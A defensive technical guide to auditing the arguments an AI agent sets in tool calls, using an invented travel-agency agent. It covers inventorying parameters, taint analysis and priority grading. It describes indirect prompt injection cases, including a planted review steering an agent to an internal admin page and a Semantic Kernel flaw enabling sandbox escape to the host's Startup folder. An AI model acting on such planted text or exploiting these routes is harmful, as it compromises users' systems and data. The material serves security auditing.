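# Auditing the parameters an AI agent can set in its tool calls: query strings, filters, selectors and file paths

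## Why the arguments of a tool call cannot be trusted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up records, opening files, fetching web pages or sending messages. The agent acts by calling functions known as tools. Developers give the model each tool's name, a plain-language description and a parameter schema, which formally lists the function's inputs and their types. Each named input is a parameter, and the value that fills it in a particular call is an argument.

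Tools pass many of their arguments to other software that interprets them. A database parses a query, a file system resolves a path, and a web client follows a URL. An outsider who can influence an argument can therefore influence what that software does. Auditing an agent's parameters means listing every parameter the model can set, finding what interprets each one, testing whether a hostile value does harm, and restricting the parameter.

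A model-controlled parameter takes its value, or part of it, from the model's output. A server-supplied parameter gets its value from the user's session or the application's configuration, and the model never receives it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, recommends that applications supply any values they already have. In its example, a customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the refund function should have no order parameter, and ordinary code should pass the order number.

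### A travel desk with six tools

Take an invented example, a travel agency whose staff use an AI agent to handle customers' bookings. No real company runs it. The agent has six tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `search_bookings(text, filter, limit)` | Searches the booking records for some words, narrows the results with a filter and returns at most `limit` of them |
| `run_report(sql)` | Runs a query in SQL, the usual language of databases, and returns the rows |
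| `read_attachment(path)` | Opens a file that a customer has sent |
| `save_export(path, format)` | Writes a list of bookings to a file |
| `read_web_page(url, selector)` | Fetches a page and returns the part that the selector, a short pattern, picks out |
| `update_booking(customer_id, booking_id, note)` | Adds a note to a customer's booking |

That makes twelve parameters, and all twelve are model-controlled.

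### One call from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks which customers leave for Lisbon next week. The application sends the model the question and the definitions of the six tools. According to OpenAI, its system places those definitions in the system message, which holds the standing instructions for the conversation, so the model receives them as text. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools to AI agents. With MCP, the application first asks each server for a list of its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification that covers this exchange, specifies the contents of the reply, mainly a name, a description and an input schema for each tool.

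The model then writes a call, usually in JSON, a common notation for data:

```json
{
  "name": "search_bookings",
  "arguments": {
    "text": "Lisbon",
    "filter": "departure >= '2026-12-07'",
    "limit": 20
  }
}
```

In *ToFu*, a study of the boundary between models and tools, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) write such a call as C = ⟨T, {a₁ = v₁, …, aₙ = vₙ}⟩, where T is the tool and each parameter aᵢ has a value vᵢ. The call is only a request, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses, and nothing happens to any booking record until other software carries it out.

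That software, the orchestrator, reads the model's output and passes the arguments of any tool call to the handler, the ordinary code that does the tool's work. The handler searches the records and returns a result, which the orchestrator adds to the conversation. The model reads the result and either writes another tool call, which repeats the process, or answers the employee, which ends it.

Anthropic notes that its model, Claude, receives a tool's schema and results but never the implementation, so a model filling in `filter` has no direct access to the code that will parse it. The tool's handler receives a string with no record of whether the employee typed it, the model composed it, or it came word for word from a customer's email.

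### How an outsider's text gets into an argument

The model draws its arguments from everything in the conversation, and after a few turns much of that is text other people wrote, such as a hotel's web page, a support ticket, an attachment, or the output of another tool. Copying from this material is a normal part of the model's work. The Model Context Protocol specification describes a shopping server that returns a basket number in one result and relies on the model to include it in the next call. The protocol treats that number as an ordinary string. A stranger's text can end up in an argument the same way, even if nobody is trying to trick the model. If a customer's email names a file, the model may well pass that name to `read_attachment`.

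An attacker can deliberately influence the arguments of a tool call through prompt injection, a term from 2022 for placing text where a model will read it to make the model act for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows it as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the system. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the definition, in which the malicious instruction arrives in material the model retrieves and the user's own message is innocent. According to David C, the weakness exists because a model predicts the next token,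 a small unit of text, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

*CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on a defence against indirect injection, distinguishes tool hijack, in which the model calls a tool the attacker chose, from parameter manipulation, in which the model calls the legitimate tool with the attacker's content in one argument. Parameter manipulation is harder to spot in a log, because the tool is the one the employee's request called for. The paper also tracks contamination, where injected text leaks into a call the attacker did not target, but does not count it as a compromise. That makes sense for scoring attackers, but an auditor has reason to be stricter, because stray text in `filter` or `sql` still reaches a parser.

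*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measured how often a model copies a planted adversarial argument into its tool call. The test used six tools, including email, calendar and file access, and paired each harmless request with a tool output containing such an argument. The model copied the argument in 88.2% of cases without the paper's defence and in 12.4% with it. The paper's other experiments include Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and the rate should not be assumed to hold for the strongest commercial models.

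Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded in 24% of cases on InjecAgent, an early benchmark of indirect injection. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reproduces the results of a more recent test. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on a single attempt 0.2% of the time and within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios for browser agents.

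Attacks through tools and documents remain more effective than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's success rates for attacks on Sol, which were about 0.05% for attacks made directly in the chat and an average of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that the agent processes. The two tests used different attacks, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Discussing an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these attacks, still advised against any production system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

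### A call can fit its schema and still do harm

A schema prevents only some errors in a tool call's arguments. OpenAI recommends leaving on its strict mode, which makes calls reliably adhere to the schema. This rules out missing fields, wrong types and parameters that the developer never defined.

A tool's schema does very little to restrict what a string contains. The Model Context Protocol specification includes a sample database tool whose `query` parameter has the type string and a one-line description. A query that deletes every booking satisfies that schema just as well as one that lists next week's departures. Ananto and colleagues point out that two string parameters need different checks if one holds SQL and the other a URL. Schemas help most where the developer can list every acceptable value. If `format` in the travel-desk agent accepts only CSV and PDF, an attacker can do almost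 nothing with it. The same tool's `path` parameter accepts any string, so the name of a system file is as valid as the name of an export.

The orchestrator does not make up for this either. In October 2026, Ananto and colleagues reported an experiment in which they asked a model to repeat text in the form of a tool call, with a tool and arguments they had chosen. When the model repeated the text, the orchestrator treated the output as a request and ran the tool. They reproduced the behaviour on six orchestrators, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's ADK 2.0. In the one transcript they print, the model's refusal comes after the tool has returned its result.

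That transcript is poor evidence of how readily a leading model would go along with such a request. It comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and two dummy tools with no side effects. The attacker also has to know the format that the orchestrator recognises. The finding that orchestrators dispatched whatever had the form of a call still holds, and that form does not show who chose the values.

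### Old sinks, with a model in front of them

Web developers have dealt with a version of this problem for nearly thirty years, and their terms apply here too. A source is a point where an outsider's data enters a program, such as a form on a web page. A sink is an operation that does harm if it receives a hostile value, such as running a command or opening a file. A guard is a check meant to stop hostile values before they reach a sink. It may use an allowlist, which accepts only what is listed, or a blocklist, which rejects only what is listed. Taint analysis traces untrusted values through a program to see whether they can reach a sink.

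In SQL injection, the classic case, an application pastes a visitor's input into a database query, and the database executes part of that input as a command. The travel-desk agent has the same structure. A customer's email is a source, and the model reads it before setting the path in a call to `read_attachment`. That call leads to a sink, because the tool's handler opens a file. A suitable guard would check that the path stays inside the attachments folder.

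Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model in this position usually passes an attacker's influence to sinks that were already dangerous (SQL engines, template renderers, XML parsers, command runners) rather than creating a new vulnerability. The model may also rewrite the value on the way, which can hurt or help the attacker. A paraphrase might spoil a carefully built string, but the model can also turn a plain-English request into working SQL, as Pedro and colleagues showed in earlier work that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss. A filter that scans incoming messages for SQL would miss such a request because it contains no SQL.

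A model does not validate untrusted text by rewriting it as a tool argument. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application for concert tickets whose assistant had a single tool, which fetched any URL the model gave it. They deliberately left the tool's handler unguarded. An attacker stored a review containing instructions, and a harmless user later asked about the concert. If the model followed the instructions, it passed the tool the address of an internal administration page that the attacker could not reach directly. In April 2026, they ran ten trials on each of seven models, and two of the seven followed the planted instructions, Llama 3.3 70B in six trials and GPT-oss 120B in five. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, never did.

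The researchers then added an allowlist of URLs to the model's instructions. Successful attacks fell to zero with GPT-oss but rose to ten out of ten with Llama. The Llama result shows that a model can fail to follow an allowlist in its prompt. It does not show that the instruction backfired, because there were few trials and the researchers had also added text to the planted review to get around the list. Enforcing the same list in the tool's handler would have blocked the internal address in every trial, whichever model wrote the call.

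David C argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection at its source by keeping a visitor's value separate from the command, so the database can never execute the value. He prefers to see a model as a confusable deputy, a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate it into misusing. He puts more weight on deterministic safeguards outside the model than on attempts to keep malicious text away from it.

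### Every argument as an attacker's input

After finding and fixing two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its own framework for building agents, Microsoft advised in May 2026 treating any tool parameter that the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. *ToFu*, by Ananto and colleagues, starts from the same assumption and tests tools by feeding them hostile values. This saves an auditor a good deal of work, because the auditor does not need to find a prompt that makes a particular model write a particular value. The auditor can give the value straight to the handler, see what happens, and consider separately how an attacker would deliver it.

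The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from PortSwigger, which makes security-testing software, points out that an MCP server is a web API and takes requests from any client that can send them. Someone who can reach the server may therefore be able to write the arguments by hand, without involving a model.

The rule is needed even for a model that resists 99.8% of single attempts, because resistance only reduces the number of hostile values that reach the handler and doesn't change what the handler does with them. An attacker who can plant text on one web page can also plant it on many. David C judges the potential damage by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. At the travel desk, a stranger could then run any SQL through `run_report`, write to any path through `save_export`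 and put a note on any customer's booking.

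## Listing every parameter the model can set

An auditor has to find every parameter the model can set before treating them all as an attacker's input. Catalogues of published tools often leave the parameters out. Ananto and colleagues used MCPCorpus, a public dataset of MCP servers, but only 55 of its 13,875 records held a schema that a program could parse, so they had to extract the tools from source code.

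To build a reliable inventory, the auditor captures the tool list as the model receives it, searches the code for anything that registers a tool, and reconciles the two lists. The auditor then breaks each parameter into its parts and marks the values that the server supplies.

### Capturing the list at run time

Auditors should capture the list from the request that the application sends to the model. An application may combine tools from several MCP servers, add some from its framework and leave others out, and only the outgoing request shows which tools the model receives. At the travel desk, the request should contain six tools, and any additional tool would need an explanation.

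Asking each MCP server for its list of tools is a useful cross-check, but the list an auditor gets may differ from the one the model has. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lets a server split its list into pages, so a script that reads only the first page can miss tools. The list can also change while the agent is running. Since the July 2026 revision, clients may keep a copy for as long as the server allows, according to the release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the model may be working from an older list than the one the auditor fetched.

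According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, that revision also stopped lists from varying between connections. On servers that follow an earlier revision, two connections may get different tools. The auditor should repeat the capture for each kind of user and with each optional feature switched on.

A capture shows tools that nobody on the project wrote, such as those from a framework or a remote server. It misses any tool that the application offers only in circumstances the auditor did not reproduce.

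### Searching the code

Code search covers that gap, because a tool that only managers can use must still be defined in the source code. The auditor searches for the code that turns an ordinary function into a tool. Many frameworks use a decorator or an attribute, a label that the programmer puts above the function. Others use a factory, a function that builds tools while the program runs, or register tools dynamically, for instance from a configuration file.

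Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, lists the constructs that a source-code analyser for agents has to recognise in common frameworks:

| Framework | What to search for |
|---|---|
| MCP and FastMCP | Tool decorators; tool registration in the server's code |
| LangChain | Tool decorators; wrappers around functions; toolkits that export tools |
| CrewAI | Tool declarations; collections of tools attached to an agent or a task |
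| AutoGen | Registration of functions or tools between agents and executors |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Function-tool wrappers; tools attached to an agent |
| Semantic Kernel | Kernel-function declarations; plugin methods |
| LlamaIndex | Wrappers around functions and queries; collections of tools |

Cui warns that dynamic registration and reflection, in which a program looks up its own functions while it runs, can leave gaps in the results. The analyser also traces JavaScript and TypeScript less thoroughly than Python. Auditors can't search a remote server's code if they don't have it.

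For their dataset, Ananto and colleagues scanned the source code of 1,778 repositories and found 24,194 tools in 1,404 of them. The other 374 may contain tools that their extractor didn't recognise. When the researchers tried to install the 1,404 servers and request their tool lists, they succeeded with only 482. The rest failed to build or offered no tools over the type of connection the researchers used. A team auditing its own agent can normally run it, so it should succeed much more often.

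### Reconciling the two lists

The auditor now matches the lists by tool name and, within each tool, by parameter name. A tool that appears in the capture but not in the project's code has come from a dependency, a remote server or dynamic registration, and someone needs to find out which. A tool that appears only in the code may be disabled or may appear for other users, so it stays in the inventory until the auditor knows which.

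Parameters can differ even when the tools are the same. Some frameworks build the schema from the function's signature, so the model also receives any parameter that a developer added for testing.

### A download helper that became a tool

One of the two flaws that Microsoft fixed in its Semantic Kernel framework, CVE-2026-25592, was of this kind. The framework's SessionsPythonPlugin lets an agent run Python code in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. Code in the sandbox cannot access the host, the machine on which the agent runs. Helper functions on the host copy files between the two.

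According to Microsoft, the download helper `DownloadFileAsync` in the .NET version was accidentally marked with the `[KernelFunction]` attribute, which exposed the function and its parameter schema to the model as a tool. The model could therefore set `localFilePath`, a parameter that only the developer's code should have controlled. This parameter determined where on the host the helper saved the file, and the helper accepted any path.

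An attacker who could inject a prompt could use this to escape the sandbox. The agent would create a malicious script inside the sandbox, then download it into the host's Windows Startup folder. Windows would run the script the next time the user signed in, giving the attacker control of the machine. The official record, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), dates from February 6, 2026 and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists no exploitation.

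In version 1.71.0 of the .NET package, Microsoft fixed the flaw by removing the attribute, so the model no longer receives the function as a tool. For developers who call the function from their own code, Microsoft also added a check that the path leads to a permitted directory. As a workaround for those who could not upgrade, MITRE describes a filter that intercepts calls to the helpers and checks `localFilePath` against an allowlist.

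The upload helper had the opposite problem in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy secrets such as SSH keys into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar protection for uploads but made it opt-in, so an auditor has to check that the application enables it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists 1.39.3 as the first fixed version of the Python package, although its description mentions only the .NET package.

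Searching the application's own code would not have revealed the download tool, because the attribute that exposed it was in the framework. A developer who added the plugin to let the agent run Python also got the download tool. A run-time capture would have shown it, even though nobody on the project had registered it.

### Expanding nested and optional parameters

A single entry in a schema can stand for many values. Suppose the travel agency replaced the string `filter` in `search_bookings` with a structured object:

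```json
"filter": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "departure": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "from": {"type": "string"},
        "to": {"type": "string"}
      }
    },
    "status": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"enum": ["booked", "cancelled"]}
    },
    "extra": {"type": "object"}
  }
}
```

The inventory would then need separate rows for `filter.departure.from`, `filter.departure.to`, the items of `filter.status`, and `filter.extra`. A short program can do most of this. The parser in *ToFu*, the testing system by Ananto and colleagues, descends into nested objects and arrays in the same way, and uses the permitted values where the schema lists them.

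The `extra` object is a free-form dictionary. Its schema names no properties, so the model can choose both the keys and the values, and a program that expands schemas will find no parameters to list inside it. The auditor has to read the handler to learn which keys it uses. If the handler passes the whole dictionary to a database library, the model may be able to set every option the library accepts.

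Parameters may also become harder to list from a schema. The AI Alliance, a consortium that publishes guides to AI software, notes that the July 2026 revision of MCP allows the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema in tool inputs. This version lets a schema refer to definitions elsewhere and offer several alternative forms for one value. An auditor needs to follow the references and list the parameters in every alternative, including those the model rarely chooses.

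Optional parameters are easy to overlook for a similar reason. Suppose `limit` is optional at the travel desk, and the handler uses 20 only when the model leaves it out. The parameter might not appear in the logs for months, but the model could set it to a million in the next call.

### Values hidden inside other values

Schema expansion stops at strings, but one string can contain several values that the handler separates. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study that scanned MCP servers for flaws, describes a case in lanhu-mcp, a server with about 1,700 GitHub stars. Its tool `lanhu_say` manages a project's messages and has a `url` parameter, which the schema declares as a string.

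The handler extracts a project number from the URL's query string, the part after the question mark, and joins it to a file path. The developer evidently expected a number, but the handler does not check for one. A hostile value could point outside the intended folder, and Sun and colleagues confirmed that they could read a file this way.

An auditor who had listed only `url` would probably have tested whether the server could be made to fetch a forbidden address, and would have missed the flaw, which was in the file access. Logs would not have helped much either, because the model normally wrote well-formed URLs with project numbers, and when the researchers first tried a hostile value, the model replaced it with a number.

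The auditor looks for strings that contain other values by reading the start of each handler for code that splits, decodes or parses a string, then gives each piece its own row. Likely candidates include URLs, comma-separated lists, JSON text inside a string, encoded tokens, and file names that contain a date or a customer number.

### Marking what the server supplies

Server-supplied parameters also belong in the inventory, with a note of where each value comes from. They never appear in the captured schema, so the auditor has to find them by comparing the handler's inputs with the schema. At the travel desk, a likely example is the folder that holds customers' attachments.

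The auditor should then check that the model cannot override the values the server supplies. If a handler accepts undeclared arguments, a call might replace one of these values by including an argument with the same name. Strict mode does not rule this out, since someone may send the request directly to an MCP server. The auditor can find out whether a value can be replaced by making a test call with the extra argument.

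The comparison also reveals values that the model sets even though the application already has them, such as the `customer_id` when an employee has that customer's record open.

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the session identifier, which earlier revisions carried in a header, outside the tool's arguments. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) advises servers that need to remember something between calls to use a handle instead, such as the shopping server's basket number, which the model passes back as an argument. An upgrade can therefore give a server a new model-controlled parameter even if it adds no features. The inventory should list the handle as model-controlled even though the server created it, because the model may send back a different one.

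### Values that arrive by a delayed route

A handle is a simple case of one tool's output becoming another tool's argument. Text can also be stored and reach an argument much later. Suppose a customer's email asks for a special meal and includes some text aimed at the model. An employee has the agent copy the request into the booking as a note, using `update_booking`. Weeks later, a colleague starts a new conversation and asks for a report. The agent calls `search_bookings`, which returns the note, and the model reads the planted text just before it writes the `sql` for `run_report`, although the email isn't in this conversation. Text can reach an argument in a similar way if the agent keeps a memory between conversations.

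*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for such routes. It begins with the tools whose inputs can reach a sink, an operation such as running a command, fetching a URL or executing SQL, and works backwards to the tools that could feed them. It connects two tools directly if a field that one returns fits a parameter of the other, for example when a search returns a URL and a download tool accepts one. It connects them indirectly if one writes to a file or database that the other later reads. These rules produce too many chains, so a language model discards those that make no sense as a task.

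*ChainFuzzer* then writes a prompt that leads the agent through each remaining chain. It compares the agent's actual calls with the intended ones, corrects the prompt, and accepts it after five successful runs in a row. Finally, it introduces a hostile value and checks whether the value reaches the sink.

The researchers applied it to 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. They found 199 tools with reachable sinks and 2,388 candidate chains, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, 302 of which required more than one tool. The hostile value came from the user in 225 cases and from outside material, such as a web page or a stored record, in 140. For flaws in network requests, it came from outside material more often (53 cases) than from the user (44), probably because retrieved pages contain many URLs.

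Wu and colleagues conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of these flaws. That is true of tests that send the agent a prompt and wait for a single unsafe call, but less so when an auditor gives hostile values directly to each handler, because the handler performs the same operation whichever tool supplied the value. Only 199 tools had reachable sinks, so some of the 365 share a tool, and one repair may close several routes. The prompts explicitly guided the agent along each chain, so the totals show which routes the applications allowed, not how often an agent would take them in ordinary use.

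Chains matter most when the hostile value is never an argument of the final tool. In an example from the same paper, an agent looks for a patch to fix a bug, downloads one, saves it as a file and runs it. The last call contains only a path, which may be acceptable. The damage comes from the contents of the file, which the tool reads when it runs. An inventory should therefore record what each handler reads from storage as well as what it receives in the call.

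*ChainFuzzer* is a good source of candidate routes, but its list may be incomplete. In a manual check of 200 extracted chains, 183 had every link correct. The researchers did not measure how many real chains the system missed, and an attacker might use a route that the language model discarded as implausible.

### The travel desk's inventory

The finished inventory has one row for each parameter and six columns. "Type" comes from the captured schema. "Parts" lists the values that the handler or a parser will separate. "Possible origins" lists the material the model might take the value from, and "Stored in" shows where the value could remain after the call. "Could the server supply it?" marks values that the application may already have. The auditor adds each parameter's interpreter and grade after tracing its handler.

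| Parameter | Type | Parts | Possible origins | Stored in | Could the server supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_bookings.text` | String | None | Employee's request, emails | Nowhere | No |
| `search_bookings.filter` | String | Field names, operators, values | Employee's request, emails, earlier results | Nowhere | No |
| `search_bookings.limit` | Integer, optional, default 20 | None | Employee's request, model's choice | Nowhere | Yes, as a fixed number |
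| `run_report.sql` | String | Commands, table and column names, values | Employee's request, stored notes, earlier results | Booking database, if the query can write | No |
| `read_attachment.path` | String | Folder, file name | Emails, stored notes | Nowhere | The folder only |
| `save_export.path` | String | Folder, file name, extension | Employee's request, emails | File system | The folder only |
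| `save_export.format` | CSV or PDF | None | Employee's request | Nowhere | No |
| `read_web_page.url` | String | Scheme, host, path, query fields | Emails, attachments, other web pages | Nowhere | No |
| `read_web_page.selector` | String | Element names, conditions | Web pages, model's choice | Nowhere | For known sites |
| `update_booking.customer_id` | String | None | Search results, emails | Nowhere | Yes, if the customer's record is open |
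| `update_booking.booking_id` | String | None | Search results, emails | Nowhere | Yes, if the booking is open |
| `update_booking.note` | String | None | Employee's request, emails, attachments | Booking record, which later searches return | No |

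## Finding what each parameter reaches, and grading it

An inventory lists what the model can set, but not what other software does with each value. To find that out, the auditor follows the value from the top of the handler to the operation that finally uses it. The parameter's name is a poor guide to what that operation will be. In lanhu-mcp, for example, part of the value of a parameter called `url` ended up in a file path.

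### Following a value through a handler

Taint analysis does this systematically. The analyst marks the sources, lists the sinks, and follows each source through assignments and function calls until it reaches a sink or an effective guard. Suppose the travel desk's `save_export` tool uses a separate program to convert the bookings:

```python
@tool
def save_export(path, format):
    target = os.path.join(EXPORT_FOLDER, path)
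    command = [CONVERTER, BOOKINGS_FILE, target]
    command.append(format)
    subprocess.run(command)
```

The model sets `path` and `format`, so both are sources. The names in capitals are constants from the application's configuration. The sink is `subprocess.run`, which starts another program.

The handler joins `path` to a folder name to make `target`, so `target` contains text from the model. It then puts `target` and `format` in a list and passes the list to the sink, so both parameters reach the sink. Joining `path` to a folder name doesn't count as a guard, because a path can lead back out of the folder.

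The trace through the Python code ends there, but the auditor still has to find out what the converter does with the two values. It opens `target` as a file to write and parses `format` as a command-line argument, which could be an option as well as a file type. The same call is therefore a sink for a file name in one position and for a command option in another, which is why sink lists often specify positions. Sun and colleagues check the first two arguments of the JavaScript function `spawn`, which starts programs, but only the first argument of `fetch`, which requests a URL.

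A guard ends the trace only if every route to the sink passes through it and it checks the value in the form the sink will receive. If the handler decodes or joins the value after the check, the sink may receive something the guard didn't check. Sun and colleagues make this point about file paths, where a check is reliable only after the last change to the path.

### Three versions of one handler

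Cui uses three small tools to show why finding a sink is only the beginning. All three run a command, but they differ in what happens to the input first. Applied to the travel desk's converter, they look like this:

```python
# A: the value reaches the sink
def convert(format):
    subprocess.run([CONVERTER, BOOKINGS_FILE, format])

# B: a constant overwrites the value
def convert(format):
    format = "csv"
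    subprocess.run([CONVERTER, BOOKINGS_FILE, format])

# C: an allowlist checks the value
def convert(format):
    if format not in ("csv", "pdf"):
        raise ValueError("Unsupported format")
    subprocess.run([CONVERTER, BOOKINGS_FILE, format])
```

A text search for `subprocess.run` finds all three versions. Taint analysis rules out version B, because the model's value never reaches the sink. It still traces `format` to the sink in version C, so an analyser that ignores guards would report both A and C, although only A lets an attacker choose what the converter receives.

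Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, collects this kind of evidence for each sensitive operation, along with the operation's likely effect. In October 2026, Cui reported that AgentSecGraph had found 23,866 candidate operations in 67 open-source agent repositories, in under an hour on a laptop. It traced a value from a recognised source to the operation in 41.15% of cases and found a possible guard in 12.88%.

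These percentages do not measure how many operations are unsafe. The analyser looks mainly at the code near each operation, so it can miss a source or a guard elsewhere in the program. It matched only 3.14% of the candidates to a framework's tool definitions, so most of the values it traced did not come from a parameter it had recognised as a tool's. It traced a value to 84% of file writes but only 8% of database operations. Cui attributes this gap to the analyser's rules and the way developers write such code. An auditor should expect to trace tools like `run_report` partly by hand.

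Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 of the repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was still awaiting disclosure. In the other 20, protections or limits on how the software is used kept the behaviour from qualifying as a vulnerability under the tested conditions. Cui did not choose the cases at random, so they don't give a vulnerability rate for agents in general, but they do suggest that an auditor who reports every route to a sink will mostly report code that already has some protection.

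### Choosing sources and sinks

A trace can also start earlier, at the model. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) treats whatever a call to a language model returns as the source. It lists 97 such calls, 49 in model providers' own interfaces and 48 in intermediate libraries such as LangChain, and uses a language model to recognise wrappers that developers have written themselves. This approach covers applications that pass a model's reply straight to a database or an interpreter without defining a tool. If a tool exists, starting at the handler's parameters is usually easier, because the orchestrator chooses the handler at run time and a static trace may lose the value there.

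TaintP2X, by He and colleagues, follows values forward from the sources and backward from 236 sink functions, and keeps the routes that meet. It found 27 of 35 known flaws, while LLMSmith, a pre-2025 system that searched for routes from a prompt to running code, found 17. In a scan of 4,772 repositories, TaintP2X reported 101 routes in 75 of them. Developers had confirmed seven as vulnerabilities by publication.

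VIPER-MCP, the scanner that Sun and colleagues built for MCP servers, starts at the handler's parameters. Its static phase makes two passes with CodeQL, GitHub's engine for querying source code. The first pass builds a graph of how values move through the whole program, including between functions, then searches it for routes with no recognised guard between a tool parameter and a sink.

The resulting alert gives a file and a line number, but a single file may define a dozen tools. The second pass identifies the affected tool by listing every function with its first and last lines and picking the smallest one that contains the start of the route. It also repeats the search and records the names of the functions at both ends, as an independent check on the route. The output gives the tool, the type of flaw and a line number, which an auditor can match to a row in the inventory. The static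 phase took an average of 83 seconds per server.

VIPER-MCP's sink lists contain 93 functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python:

| Type of sink | JavaScript and TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands | 14 | 57 |
| Requesting URLs | 10 | 84 |
| Using files | 69 | 133 |

The lists are long, but they cover only three types of flaw. At the travel desk, VIPER-MCP could report `url`, `format` and both `path` parameters. It would miss `sql`, the most powerful parameter, because the tool doesn't model database sinks. In Sun and colleagues' test on 130 vulnerable servers, it missed ten whose flaws were of types it doesn't model, such as SQL injection.

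A longer list would still miss `customer_id`, because the tool is meant to look up customers and the same database call can be harmless or breach privacy depending on which ID it receives. Ananto and colleagues object to fixed sink lists for a similar reason, and derive their checks from each argument's documentation instead. An auditor can do the same by hand, by writing down what each parameter is supposed to refer to and who may use it.

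### How analysers treat guards

Automated tools often can only estimate whether a guard works. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that gives each finding a confidence score. It recognises 12 ways of defining a tool in Python. A dangerous operation inside a tool starts at 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the scanner finds a recognised safety measure on the route to the operation, it multiplies the score by 0.20. It then hides any finding below 0.30 as a likely false alarm.

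A finding inside a tool thus falls to 0.18 if no other adjustment applies, and is hidden from the results. That is reasonable if the safety measure is a parameterised query. But the scanner also accepts `isinstance()`, a Python function that checks a value's type. A handler could use it only to confirm that `path` is a string, and a hostile path would pass that check. An auditor using Agent Audit should therefore review the hidden findings on tools that open files, fetch URLs or run commands.

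Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 42 flaws they had annotated themselves. It found 40, with six false positives. More than half of the 42 were exposed credentials or unsafe MCP configurations, so the total is weak evidence of how well its taint analysis works, though it did find all 19 injection and code-execution flaws. It follows values only within a single function, so it would lose track of `format` if the travel desk moved the converter call into a helper function.

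He and colleagues have a language model judge whether each guard is effective and whether an outsider can influence the prompt. In their large scan, these checks reduced false positives from 168 to 36, but they also reduced the number of real flaws reported from 95 to 78. This is a good tradeoff for a team scanning thousands of repositories. A team auditing a single agent has far fewer alerts to read, so it can check the rejected ones too.

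A correct trace may not lead to a working attack, so auditors also need to test the running software. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentLens* that their system confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, an application for building agents, while Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities there.

### Five grades

Once the auditor knows what interprets a parameter's value, they can grade the parameter by how much an attacker can express through it, from a choice between two words to a complete program. The five grades below are a working aid for deciding the order of an audit, and no standards body has adopted them.

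| Grade | How software uses the value | Example | What a guard has to decide | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice | Selects an item from a short list that the handler enforces | A currency code | Is the value on the list? | 0 |
| Plain value | Stores, displays, compares or counts it without parsing it | `note` | Is its length or size acceptable? | 1 |
| Locator | Opens, fetches or changes the thing it names | `url` | May this user reach that thing? | 2 |
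| Expression | Parses it in a small language | `filter` | Which fields, operators or options may it use? | 3 |
| Program text | Runs it in a full language | `sql` | What may the program do? | 4 |

A parameter with several parts takes the highest grade among them. The same applies to a parameter that reaches several sinks.

The `format` parameter shows why the grade should depend on the sink. The travel desk's handler appends the value to the converter's command line without checking it, and the converter may parse it as an option. That makes `format` an expression, even though its name suggests a fixed choice and its schema allows only CSV and PDF. In strict mode, the schema may stop a model from writing any other value, but it does not stop someone from sending one directly to a server that doesn't validate requests. If the handler adopted the allowlist in version C, `format` would become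 a fixed choice.

The `path` parameter in the same tool reaches the same call but remains a locator. The handler joins it to a folder, so the converter reads the result as a file name, never as an option.

### Deciding what to test first

Ranking parameters by grade alone would put a selector that picks a heading from a web page above a path that can overwrite any file. The priority rule therefore adds points for effect and privilege, then accounts for guards.

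Effect is the worst thing a hostile value could add to what the call was meant to do. It scores 0 if the value adds nothing serious, 1 if it could expose data or contact a forbidden system, and 2 if it could change data, delete data or run code. Privilege scores 1 if the handler can reach more than the current user is allowed to, and 0 otherwise. The auditor adds both scores to the points for the grade, for a total between 0 and 7, and tests the highest totals first.

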